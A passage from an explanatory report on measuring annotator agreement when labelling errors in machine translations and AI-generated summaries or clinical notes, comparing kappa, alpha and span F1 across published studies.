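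A similar rubric could help with the Lyon summary. If its readers are doctors deciding whether to prescribe the drug, the omission of nausea could change what they do or tell patients, so a "minor" rating is hard to defend.

### Should omissions, distortions and additions have equal weights?

Severity already accounts for much of the difference between the three classes. Freitag and colleagues report how often professional translators rated each type of error as major:

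| Error type | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 27.2% | 71.5% |
| Omission | 13.4% | 61.3% |
| Addition | 6.7% | 40.2% |

Mistranslations therefore receive larger penalties on average even when all error types have the same weight, and giving them a higher weight would partly count the same harm twice. The order of severity may also differ for other kinds of text. In Anderson and colleagues' audit of AI scribes, most of the errors that could have caused severe harm or death were omissions.

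Unequal weights make more sense when a client cares about something that the severity grades don't cover. Lommel and colleagues suggest giving accuracy more weight than style in legal texts, and style more weight in marketing. A hospital might decide that its software must never invent an examination, even when the invented result is harmless, because doctors would stop trusting the notes. Raising the weight of omissions would not make up for checkers often missing them, since a missed omission adds no points at any weight.

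It is probably best to start with equal weights and report the points for each class separately. If a software update cuts a scribe's omissions from 20 points to 5 but raises its additions from 5 to 20, the total stays the same, but users now need to check mainly for invented content rather than missing content.

Real translations show similar differences. In Freitag and colleagues' English to German data, machine translations had nearly three times as many total penalty points as human translations. But the human translations had more than twice as many points for additions, perhaps because the translators added words to make the text read better. Someone who saw only the totals would miss that the machine translations did better on additions.

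## Measuring agreement between annotators and raising it

As in the Lyon example, one disagreement about severity can change a short text's score a lot. Before a hospital relies on such scores, it needs to know how often its annotators disagree. The usual way to find out is to have two or more people annotate the same texts independently and then to compare the results.

### Comparing labels

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 sentences from AI-drafted notes and label each one faithful or unfaithful.

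| | B says faithful | B says unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **A says faithful** | 80 | 6 |
| **A says unfaithful** | 6 | 8 |

They gave the same label to 88 sentences, so their *raw agreement* is 88%. But each of them called 86 sentences faithful, and two people who handed out that many "faithful" labels at random would often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

Kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

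The chance that both would say "faithful" is 0.86 × 0.86, and the chance that both would say "unfaithful" is 0.14 × 0.14. These add up to about 0.76, the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 0.50, which means the annotators achieved only half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

Kappa also depends on how common errors are. In each row of this table, the annotators agree on 88 sentences and split evenly on 12.

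| Both say faithful | Both say unfaithful | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 44 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 80 | 8 | 88% | 0.50 |
| 87 | 1 | 88% | 0.08 |

James (2026) calls this the kappa paradox in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures. Kappa can fall when the software improves, simply because errors become rare. James describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, that is more stable in such cases. It gives about 0.84 for the middle row and 0.86 for the last. But in the last row, the annotators agreed on only one of the 13 sentences that at least one of them called unfaithful. If the purpose is to find rare errors, kappa's low value is the more useful warning.

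*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to three or more annotators. For each item, it measures the share of pairs of annotators who agree:

Agreement on an item = sum of n × (n − 1) over all labels ÷ (m × (m − 1))

Here m is the number of annotators and n is the number who chose a particular label. If two annotators call an error an omission and a third calls it a distortion, one pair out of three agrees. The share of agreeing pairs, averaged over all items, replaces raw agreement in the kappa formula. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's overall share.

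*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

Alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

For the 100 sentences, the observed disagreement is 0.12 and the expected disagreement is about 0.24, so alpha is also about 0.50. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped items. It can also weight some disagreements more heavily than others, which suits severity grades. If the distance between grades is squared, a dispute between minor and major counts a quarter as much as one between minor and critical. Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that such weighted coefficients may suit many annotation tasks better, but that their values are harder to interpret. One reason for caution is that changing the weights changes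 alpha even when the annotations stay the same.

### Comparing spans

Annotators who can mark errors anywhere don't produce a fixed list of items to compare. Researchers often use *span F1* instead:

Span F1 = 2 × matching spans ÷ (A's spans + B's spans)

If annotator A marks four errors, annotator B marks six, and three match, span F1 is (2 × 3) ÷ (4 + 6), or 0.6. Span F1 does not correct for chance agreement.

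Measured agreement depends heavily on what counts as a match. Suppose a summary says "The drug cut pain by 50% in patients in Lyon", but the source gives 30%. Annotator A marks "50%" and annotator B marks "cut pain by 50%".

| What has to match | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether the sentence contains an error | Full agreement |
| Spans that overlap at all | F1 of 1 |
| Individual words | F1 of 0.4 |
| Exact spans | F1 of 0 |

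None of these figures is the correct one. Exact matching shows no agreement, although both annotators noticed the wrong number. Comparing whole sentences can hide a dispute, because B may also have objected to the claim that the drug caused the fall. It also counts two annotators as agreeing when they find completely different errors in the same sentence.

Published figures vary in the same way. In Thellmann and colleagues' study of translated test items, GPT-5.2 agreed with the professional translators on which items contained an error, with an F1 of 0.95. When the same annotations were compared character by character, the F1 was 0.48. A judge that flagged every item would also have scored well on the first measure, because the translators marked about six errors per item on average.

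Agreement measured over larger units isn't always higher after correcting for chance. When the researchers compared five automatic annotators with one another, alpha was 0.037 for whether an item contained an error and 0.128 for where the errors were. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) calculated kappa by sentence, so it warns against comparing its results directly with Lommel and colleagues' word-level figures.

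Annotators find it especially hard to agree on the location of omissions. Stymne and Ahrenberg, in *On the practice of error analysis for machine translation evaluation*, marked missing words by their position in the source sentence. They agreed on 10 missing content words when the position had to match and on 22 when it didn't. A list of required facts avoids much of this disagreement because each annotator judges whether the same facts are present or absent, so their agreement can be measured with ordinary kappa.

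Alpha also has a version for freely marked spans, often called *unitized alpha*, which Krippendorff (2014) sets out in detail in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*. It has the same general form but measures disagreement by length. Text that only one annotator marked counts as disagreement, and so does text that both marked but labeled differently. The expected disagreement comes from pairing all the spans with one another, regardless of where they are or who marked them. The measure ignores text that both annotators left unmarked, so a long stretch of correct text can't inflate the result.

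In Krippendorff's worked example, two observers mark and label parts of the same text. The observed disagreement is 7.8 and the expected disagreement is 15.24, so alpha is 1 − 7.8 ÷ 15.24, or about 0.49. Related coefficients for the same annotations are 0.34 for separating marked from unmarked text and 0.46 for labelling the text that both observers marked.

### Do the usual thresholds apply?

Researchers commonly treat a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.667 as acceptable and 0.8 or more as strong. According to *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022), Krippendorff called 0.667 the "lowest conceivable limit" but did not expect such guidelines to extend to material as complex as translations. The paper describes a set of translations with an alpha of about 0.35, even though different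 people's translations of the same text were clearly more alike than translations of different texts.

Alpha can also be low because the ratings hardly vary. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators rated the evidence and justifications that language models gave for their verdicts on German claims. Mean alpha was 0.157, yet 73% of their ratings were within one point of each other. The paper concludes that the annotators had no large disagreements. But if nearly every answer gets one of two neighbouring ratings, better and worse answers differ by only one point, and the annotators don't agree on which answers are better.

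Small samples make strict thresholds even less meaningful. For the 100 sentences above, an approximate 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.24 to 0.77, so the annotators' true agreement could be poor or well above 0.667. James recommends reporting these intervals, and cites researchers who would replace universal thresholds with benchmarks from repeating the same task.

A more useful question is probably whether the disagreement would change a decision. If two annotators disagree about many errors but both find that one AI scribe omits far more than another, a hospital can still choose between the products. But an alpha of 0.8 could be too low if a single annotator decides whether each note goes into a patient's record.

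### Counts, percentages and omission tags

Even the way researchers calculate error scores can determine whether agreement reaches the usual threshold. In *Reporting Scores and Agreement for Error Annotation Tasks*, Popović and Belz (2022) used machine translations of English film and product reviews into Croatian. Four people annotated each translation, marking words that changed the source's meaning and inserting "XX" where something was missing. Alpha was 0.705 when the researchers compared the number of marked words, but 0.567 when they divided that number by the length of the translation.

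The tags were part of the reason, because each one added a word to the text. In one five-word translation, all four annotators marked two errors. For three of them, that was 40% of the words. The fourth marked one of the errors as an omission, which brought the text to six words and the figure to 33%. Some annotators also separated punctuation from words, which had the same effect.

For omissions alone, the result was reversed, with an alpha of 0.236 for counts and 0.645 for percentages of words. In one three-word passage, one annotator marked two omissions and two others marked one. Each omission added a word to the passage's length, so the first annotator's rate was two words in five (40%) and the others' was one in four (25%). Dividing by length made the twofold difference look smaller, but the annotators still disagreed about how much was missing.

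A third method divides the number of errors of each type by the annotator's total number of errors. This can make annotators who agree seem to disagree. If two annotators mark the same mistranslation and one also marks a wrong verb form, the mistranslation is 100% of one annotator's errors and 50% of the other's. For mistranslations, alpha was 0.941 with counts and 0.709 with this method.

Popović and Belz recommend raw counts for measuring agreement. Their figures for separate error types should be interpreted cautiously because the four annotators only marked errors, and one of the researchers classified them afterwards. An alpha of 0.941 therefore doesn't mean that four people independently chose the label "mistranslation". Two annotators can also have identical counts but disagree about where the errors are, as when each marks two words in different places. If a hospital needs a rate,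 it should divide the error count by something annotators can't alter, such as the number of required facts.

### Discussion, guidelines and training

Discussing annotations can raise agreement a lot. In *On the origin of errors*, Daems, Macken and Vandepitte had two evaluators annotate students' Dutch translations of four English newspaper articles, some translated from scratch and others corrected from machine translation. The evaluators worked separately, then discussed each other's annotations. For errors of meaning, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.79 and raw agreement from 42% to 82%. For errors in the Dutch itself, kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.65.

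Much of that increase came from evaluators revising annotations they had just discussed, so it doesn't show that they would agree on a new text. A later round, in which the same evaluators annotated uncorrected machine translations of the articles, gives better evidence. Their kappa for errors of meaning was 0.46 before any discussion and 0.92 afterwards. The rise from 0.31 to 0.46 may reflect what they had learned, but the uncorrected translations could also have been easier to annotate.

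Stymne and Ahrenberg tested agreement on new material more directly. They annotated 50 sentences of English to Swedish machine translation, discussed the problem cases, wrote 23 guidelines and annotated another 50 sentences. One guideline was to assume the fewest changes that would make a garbled passage acceptable. The table shows their agreement on errors, calculated like span F1 but within each sentence.

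| Level of detail | Before guidelines | After guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, extra, wrong or misplaced words | 77% | 80% |
| With linguistic types, such as wrong sense | 68% | 74% |
| With further grammatical detail | 62% | 71% |

The guidelines improved agreement more for the detailed categories, but the four broad categories still had the highest agreement. Both annotators were researchers who designed the categories, so other people might need longer guidelines to agree as often.

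Feedback, selected examples and practice can make new annotators more consistent, according to research James cites. A qualification test can then screen out people who don't read carefully. The test could use the attention check from Kocmi and colleagues, who replaced parts of translations with nonsense, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." Annotators with MQM experience marked the nonsense 76% of the time.

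Such a test catches carelessness but not different interpretations of "omission". For clinical notes, the test should also include borderline cases, such as a fact under the wrong heading, with answers the hospital has settled in advance. Excluding annotators only because they disagree with the others would automatically raise agreement, and it might remove the person who notices the most errors.

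### Comparing outputs and revising annotations

An annotator who sees two translations of the same text side by side can notice when both contain the same mistake. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, using professional translators and MQM error labels. The same three people annotated each news translation both alone and beside another translation. The researchers then used each person's error scores to determine which translation that person preferred, or whether the two tied.

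Alpha for these preferences rose from 0.235 to 0.359 for English to German but only from 0.218 to 0.251 for Chinese to English. The researchers excluded the Chinese segments rated by one person who marked far more errors than the others. When annotators gave a preference without marking errors, alpha was about 0.24 for both language pairs, so marking errors seems to have helped.

Individual annotators became much more consistent when they saw the two German translations side by side. When both translations contained the same error, an annotator marked it in the same place 79% of the time, up from 45%. This matters when comparing two AI scribes, because an annotator who penalises one scribe for an omission should penalise the other for it too. A hospital checking a single note can't use this method because it has no second note for comparison.

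Annotators can also revise completed annotations. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to revise either their own annotations or a colleague's. Those revising their own kept more than 80% of the errors unchanged and added new ones equal to 30% to 41% of the original number. Most of the benefit of revision therefore seems to come from finding errors they missed the first time.

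To check whether revision improved agreement, the researchers compared one person's revised annotations with those of two other people, one of whom had revised the other's work. Neither side had seen the other's annotations. Character-level F1 rose from 0.306 to 0.359 for Chinese to English and from 0.324 to 0.394 for English to German. These gains are much smaller than the one from discussion in Daems and colleagues' study, but they are better evidence of improvement because the two sides could not copy each other.

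### Help from a model

A model can mark likely errors before a person starts annotating. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), a program based on GPT-4 marked possible errors in English-to-German translations. Professional translators then kept, changed or deleted the marks, added their own and gave each translation an overall score. The researchers had different annotators repeat the work to measure agreement.

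With the model's help, the correlation between the two groups' overall scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533. For scores calculated from the marked errors, it rose from 0.327 to 0.671, but the researchers attribute that increase to the shared marks. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds. The time per segment fell only from 58 to 52 seconds, because annotators ended up with more than three times as many marked errors.

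Annotators who had the model's help still caught errors it had missed. The researchers planted nonsense that the model had left unmarked, and these annotators marked it 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without help. But nonsense is easy to recognise, and subtle omissions might be easier to miss when a model has already marked several other errors.

Riley and colleagues tested the opposite risk by planting false errors among existing annotations. Annotators left 12.8% of them unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 24.8% in English-to-German. One annotator kept 78.8%, so an average can hide a person who accepts most false errors.

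### Removing error types

In Error Span Annotation, annotators mark error spans, rate their severity and give an overall score. They don't choose error types, so they can't disagree about them. In Kocmi and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between different groups' scores was 0.482 with this method and 0.281 with MQM.

The two methods were not compared under the same conditions. Both Error Span Annotation groups used the same interface, but the earlier MQM annotators had used a different interface and order from the new ones, and had marked about seven times as many errors per segment. When annotators repeated their work two months later, Error Span Annotation did better than MQM on one correlation measure and worse on another.

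The two sets of MQM annotations still show how agreement falls as the criteria for a match get stricter. About 50% of errors overlapped with one in the other set, but only 24% also had the same category, and 10% had the same category and severity. Removing categories avoids part of that drop but loses information that developers need. For AI output, it is usually better to merge two types that annotators keep confusing, if nobody needs the distinction.

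### When higher agreement is misleading

Suppose two annotators each find a different error in a clinical note. Their span F1 is 0. If a model first marks three other errors and both annotators keep them, each annotator now has four errors, three of which match. Their F1 rises to 0.75, although they still agree on none of the errors they found themselves.

Shared marks can also lead annotators to miss the same errors. LLM judges are worse at finding omissions than other errors, so two people who rely on a model's marks could agree almost perfectly that a note is faithful when it omits an allergy. The marks may also be biased if the model that made them wrote some of the outputs. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan found that a GPT-4 translation system ranked first when GPT-4 marked the errors, and they warn that their method favours systems built on the same model.

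Discussion can have a similar effect if a junior annotator defers to a senior one. Time pressure can also have this effect, since people in a hurry may all notice only the obvious errors. Even independent annotators can share a mistake. If "No known drug allergies" is wrongly listed in the guidelines as harmless when nobody discussed allergies, annotators who follow them will agree and still miss a dangerous addition.

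To find out how much agreement comes from copying, a team can have people annotate a random part of the sample from scratch. It can also give annotators marks from different models, as Riley and colleagues did, and calculate agreement separately for the errors that people added. To check whether annotators accept bad suggestions or stop looking for errors the model missed, the team can add false marks to the suggestions and remove some correct ones.

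### What to report

A single agreement figure can't show whether annotators disagree about where the errors are or how to label them. In Stymne and Ahrenberg's sample with guidelines, the two annotators marked 310 errors in the same place and gave 266 of them (about 86%) the same label. Another 287 errors, nearly half of the total, were in places where only one annotator had marked an error.

A study should report at least these four figures:

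| Figure | What to compare | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether each sentence contains an error, and whether each required fact is missing | Raw agreement with kappa or alpha |
| Location | Where the annotators marked errors | Span F1 with the matching rule, or unitized alpha |
| Type | The labels on errors that both annotators found | Kappa or alpha, with a table of confused types |
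| Severity | The grades on errors that both annotators found | Weighted kappa or alpha |

Readers also need some details to interpret the figures:

- the number of texts, errors and annotators, with a confidence interval for each coefficient
- the annotators' qualifications and training, and any exclusions
- the agreement before discussion as well as after it
- whether annotators saw a colleague's or a model's marks
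- separate results for omissions, with the rule for where to mark them
- the raw annotations, so that others can recalculate agreement with a different unit

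## How well annotators agree in practice

Studies of translation from 2014 to 2026 have repeatedly found only low or moderate agreement about errors. Agreement about hallucinations varies much more, from no better than in translation in some studies to almost perfect in others.

### Early studies of translation

In 2014, Lommel and colleagues reported an early test of MQM. Professional translators marked errors in 150 sentences for each of four language pairs (English with Spanish and English with German, in both directions). Three to five translators worked on each pair and chose from 20 error types. The researchers picked "near misses", translations that needed only one to three edits, so that errors would seldom overlap.

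Kappa, calculated word by word for each pair of translators, ranged from 0.18 to 0.36 and averaged 0.30. The translators also differed in how many errors they found. In the same Spanish to English sentences, one marked 98 and another 255. WMT's assessors had a somewhat higher kappa for these language pairs, between 0.25 and 0.49, when they graded translations between 2011 and 2013. The comparison is rough because grading a sentence is a very different task from labelling its words.

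Lommel and colleagues found three causes of disagreement. The first was where an error begins and ends. The Spanish sentence about the fascist pig also said that a student "había sido" (had been) to Eton instead of "había ido" (had gone). One translator marked "sido" and another marked "había sido". Two of the three translators found the same types of error in this sentence, but their kappa was only 0.53 because they marked different words.

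The second cause was that several types could fit the same error. Translators often disagreed about whether to label an error "mistranslation" or "terminology", and tended to use "mistranslation" for longer passages and "terminology" for single words. They were also unsure how specific to be. If no type of grammar error quite fitted, some chose the nearest one and others used the general label "grammar".

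Finally, translators disagreed about whether something was wrong at all, or wrong enough to mark. In 7.6% to 15.4% of comparisons, depending on the language pair, one translator considered a sentence free of errors and another did not.

The next table shows how often one translator used a label in a sentence and another did not use it anywhere in that sentence.

| Error type | Disagreement across the four language pairs |
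|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 22.8% to 27.1% of sentences |
| Function words | 7.6% to 30.4% |
| Terminology | 12.9% to 24.5% |
| Word order | 4.4% to 8.9% |
| Omission | 5.2% to 7.6% |
| Addition | 2.1% to 4.8% |

These percentages are not evidence that translators agreed well about omissions and additions. They are shares of all sentences, so agreement on a rare error type always looks high. If two translators each marked omissions in 4% of the sentences, but never in the same ones, they would disagree about only 8% of the sentences while agreeing on no omissions.

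Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018), in *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, compared annotations by sentence to avoid having to match error spans. Two annotators with similar training marked errors in three systems' Croatian translations of 100 English news sentences. Kappa was 0.64 for whether a sentence contained any error and 0.51 for the error types overall. The annotators sometimes discussed difficult sentences, which probably raised these figures.

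Annotators agreed less about better translations. On whether a sentence contained any error, kappa was 0.80 for the weakest system, 0.67 for the middle one and 0.51 for the best, which was the only neural system. Rare errors can't explain this drop, because even the neural translations averaged more than one error per sentence. Klubička and colleagues suspect that errors in fluent text are more debatable. If so, annotators may agree less about AI output as it improves.

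The two annotators ranked the systems in the same order, although one was consistently stricter. The stricter annotator found 317, 276 and 178 errors in the three sets of translations, and the other found 264, 199 and 132.

Freitag and colleagues had six professional translators for each language pair and assigned three to mark each segment. They compared the translators' average penalty scores instead of calculating kappa. The strictest translator's average was 45% higher than the most lenient one's for English to German and 79% higher for Chinese to English. Some of that difference may come from the texts, because each translator worked on a different selection of documents.

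Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, later measured agreement on the English to German annotations and found a kappa of 0.208 for segments and an alpha of 0.456 for spans. Their own project used 13 error types across eight translation tasks. Kappa for segments ranged from 0.234 to 0.544, with a mean of 0.35, and the mean alpha for spans was 0.57. The averages printed in the paper are slightly lower because they include the figures for the older annotations. The project's annotators practised on a few texts and revised the annotations they disagreed on before starting, and other experts later reviewed their work, which may have raised the figures.

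Experts disagree about which of two translations is better, as well as about error labels. Before the main project, Yan and colleagues showed six experts 40 pairs of translations, one by GPT-4 and one by a professional, and asked which was better. Any two experts chose the same translation between 50% and 82.5% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%.

Averaging over many texts can still give a reliable ranking of systems. Freitag and colleagues estimated that, with one translator per segment, a team must annotate 951 segments per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English to come close to the ranking from the study's full data. A hospital comparing two AI scribes may therefore need to annotate many notes.

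### Seventy language pairs

The broadest evidence comes from Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, a study by researchers at Apple published in October. They used three collections of annotated translations:

- Their own collection covers 70 language pairs. Two people independently annotated each translation, using 21 error types. Most passages come to about 140 words, and the annotators were professionals or, for some rare languages, linguists.
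- The WMT23 collection covers English to German and Chinese to English, with three annotations of each translation.
- The WMT25 collection covers 14 language pairs. Its annotators used Error Span Annotation, which has no error types.

Alpha for the scores was below 0.667 in most settings. In the 70-pair collection, human annotators reached 0.667 for only a few pairs, including Russian to English and Chinese to English. Agreement was generally lowest for pairs that didn't involve English, such as Korean to Chinese. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, alpha was close to zero or negative, so one person's score was almost no help in predicting the other's. Almaghout and colleagues acknowledge that 0.667 may be an unrealistic target for this kind of work, but an alpha of zero would be too low even for a more lenient target.

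They also asked four language models to annotate the same translations. The table gives span F1. Two spans matched if they shared at least one character and, in the rows for a particular type, had the same label. The "Human" column compares people with each other, and each of the other columns compares one model with people.

| Collection and error type | Human | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
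|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT23, any type | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| WMT23, mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| WMT23, omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| WMT23, addition | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 70 pairs, any type | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 70 pairs, mistranslation | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 70 pairs, omission | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
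| 70 pairs, addition | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Even when two annotations counted as a match if they shared a single character, regardless of error type, agreement was only 0.51 on the WMT23 translations and 0.36 across the 70 pairs. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which text to mark as an error.

The models' results for omissions resemble what Fox and colleagues found with clinical notes. On the WMT23 translations, GPT-OSS agreed with people about mistranslations as well as people agreed with each other, but its F1 for omissions was 0.14, compared with 0.36 for people. Gemini came much closer to the human score. This suggests the weakness varies a lot between models, though the WMT23 annotations were already public, so some models may have seen them in training.

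Annotators also rarely agreed that a passage was free of errors. F1 for error-free passages was 0.10 on the WMT23 translations and 0.18 across the 70 pairs. In a passage of several paragraphs, one annotator will usually find a small flaw that another would ignore. Asking annotators whether a note contains any errors is probably a bad idea for the same reason.

Annotators did not consistently agree more about major errors than about minor ones. On the WMT23 translations, F1 was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor errors, but across the 70 pairs it was 0.20 for major errors and 0.27 for minor ones.

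### Do models agree with people better than people do?

Gemini's overall MQM scores agreed with the human scores significantly better than the human scores agreed with each other in 25 of the 70 language pairs, and significantly worse in seven. DeepSeek did better in three pairs and worse in 55.

Gemini's successes are less impressive than they sound, because 20 of the 25 were language pairs without English, where the human annotators agreed least. If two people's scores are close to random, a model can easily agree with each of them more than they agree with each other, and it may still be wrong. Almaghout and colleagues warn against treating such results as evidence that a model can replace people.

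They propose using the models to find faulty annotations. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, Gemini agreed much better with one set of human annotations than with the other, which suggests that one set had a problem. Someone would still have to check which set was faulty, because Gemini and one group of annotators could share a mistake.

Models did worse than people at locating errors. Almaghout and colleagues report that the best automatic systems at the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT25) reached a character-level F1 of only 9% to 13%, compared with 47% for people. On the WMT25 translations, they found a similar but smaller gap, with 0.43 for people and 0.16 to 0.18 for the four models. They also cite a 2025 study by Kasner and colleagues, which used translations from the 2024 conference and found that people consistently agreed with each other about error spans more than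 models agreed with people.

Part of the difficulty is in recording where each error occurs. The models had to give the position of each error as a character count, but at least 80% of those positions did not match the words they had quoted, so the researchers had to search for the quoted words instead. Kasner and colleagues had the same problem. Anyone who uses a model to mark errors should ask for the exact words and find them with ordinary software.

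None of the four models is among the strongest now available. DeepSeek and Qwen also ran without reasoning, and GPT-OSS used little. Current models may well do better, but disagreement between human annotators would limit their scores too when people are the benchmark. If two professionals agree with each other at 0.36, a perfect annotator could not score highly against both.

### Agreement about hallucinations

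Pagnoni and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each of 4,942 sentences from news summaries. The workers' agreement on whether a sentence was faithful to the article had a kappa of 0.58. On average, 91% of the workers agreed with the majority, which implies that all three gave the same answer for about 73% of the sentences.

Kappa for the type of error was 0.39 with eight categories. This figure covers only sentences that all three workers called unfaithful, so it leaves out borderline cases and mainly measures how well people could classify fairly clear errors.

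The majority's judgement was more reliable than any single worker's. An expert checked 201 of the labels and agreed with the majority at a kappa of 0.86. The sample came from only 20 summaries, but the result suggests that several ordinary annotators can together produce good labels even if they often disagree.

Most annotators for Bao and colleagues' FaithBench specialised in detecting hallucinations. Two or three of them labelled each summary independently, then discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, alpha could be as low as 0. Afterwards it was 0.748 for clear cases, which were either consistent with the source or contained an unwanted hallucination. It fell to 0.679 when harmless ("benign") hallucinations counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when "questionable" became a third category. Expertise didn't guarantee agreement here, and the figures after discussion partly reflect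 annotators persuading each other.

Checking a long source is harder still. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRIVIA+, a collection of 3,224 AI answers based on supplied documents. Half of the documents are longer than 2,800 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Annotators labelled each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (for remarks such as "this is based on my understanding of the article"). Kappa was 0.46 where three people had voted independently.

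After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, that figure should have been at least 92%, so they may have made some of the same mistakes. The researchers collected up to six votes per sentence in the first round of annotation and removed several of the weaker annotators before the second.

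The highest agreement figures come from question answering in Arabic. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for hallucination detectors that used two collections of AI answers, HalluScore and HalluTruthQA. For HalluScore, two annotators labelled 14,059 answers by 17 models, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. For HalluTruthQA, by Bekhouche and colleagues, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for the hallucination's broad type and 0.80 for its narrow type.

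### The results side by side

The table shows the main figures for human annotators. "Categories" is the number of labels treated as distinct. The table also marks cases where two people compared their work before the researchers calculated agreement.

| Study | Unit | Categories | Annotators per item | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lommel and colleagues, 2014 | Word | 20 error types | 3 to 5 translators | Cohen's kappa | 0.30 |
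| Klubička and colleagues | Sentence | 2 | 2, with some discussion | Cohen's kappa | 0.64 |
| Yan and colleagues, own data | Segment | 13 error types | 2 experts, trained together | Cohen's kappa | 0.35 |
| Almaghout and colleagues, WMT23 | Span | Type ignored | 3 | F1 | 0.51 |
| Almaghout and colleagues, 70 pairs | Span | Type ignored | 2 | F1 | 0.36 |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Sentence | 2 | 3 crowd workers | Fleiss' kappa | 0.58 |
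| Pagnoni and colleagues | Unfaithful sentence | 8 | 3 crowd workers | Fleiss' kappa | 0.39 |
| Bao and colleagues | Summary | 2 | 2 or 3, after discussion | Alpha | 0.68 |
| Bao and colleagues | Summary | 3 | 2 or 3, after discussion | Alpha | 0.58 |
| Chen and colleagues | Sentence | Probably 4 | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.46 |
| Alansari and colleagues, HalluScore | Answer | 2 | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.94 to 0.98 |
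| Alansari and colleagues, HalluTruthQA | Answer | 2, 5 and 22 | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.92, 0.86 and 0.80 |

Most of these figures can't be ranked because they use different measures and units. The 0.30 from 2014 measures agreement on words and the 0.64 from 2018 measures agreement on whole sentences, so the rise isn't evidence that translators got better at using MQM.

The most comparable agreement figures from the two fields are kappas for a yes-or-no judgement about a sentence. Klubička and colleagues' annotators reached 0.64 on whether a translated sentence contains any error, and Pagnoni and colleagues' annotators reached 0.58 on whether a summary sentence is unfaithful. The translation annotators had more training and could discuss hard cases, which might account for the small difference. These figures don't clearly show a difference in reliability between hallucination labels and translation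 labels.

### Why agreement about hallucinations varies so much

Having a known answer seems to matter most. HalluScore's annotators had a verified answer to each question, along with supporting evidence. One question was in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. According to the verified answer, he graduated from the University of Damascus, in 1945. A model replied "In the year 1945", and the annotators labelled this a hallucination because it accepts the wrong university. The question is misleading, but someone who has the verified answer can quickly spot the false premise.

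TRIVIA+ also gives annotators a source, but they have to find and interpret the relevant part. In an example from its guidelines, an answer says that the American water polo team scored on three of its five extra-player shots. The article confirms the three goals but breaks off before giving the number of attempts. The right label is "not mentioned", which an annotator could easily miss after reading thousands of words. In Valjakka and colleagues' study of short quiz answers, by contrast, two people agreed on 271 of 300 labels.

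In translation, the same kind of annotators sometimes had a clear rule to apply. Almaghout and colleagues found that the human annotators' alpha on the WMT25 scores for English to Egyptian Arabic was above 0.90 for every kind of text, far higher than for most other languages. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and the annotators followed an instruction to give zero to any translation in the wrong variety. The four models had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores, so their agreement with the annotators was negative.

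High agreement in that case reflects how easy the rule was to apply, not how well people judged the quality of Egyptian Arabic. Similarly, HalluScore's kappa shows that two people can reliably compare an answer with a key, but checking a clinical note against a consultation is a different task. A list of required facts could make the two tasks more alike, but none of these studies tried that.

The number of categories matters too, though less. Agreement fell in all three hallucination studies that reported it at more than one level of detail. The drop was 0.12 in HalluTruthQA, from two categories to 22, and about 0.10 in FaithBench, from two to three. It was 0.19 in Pagnoni and colleagues' study, although their second figure covers fewer sentences. But HalluTruthQA's annotators still agreed better on 22 types than Pagnoni and colleagues' workers did on two, so extra categories can't explain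 most of the spread. (If its kappa for types also includes answers without a hallucination, the easy agreement on those would raise the figure.)

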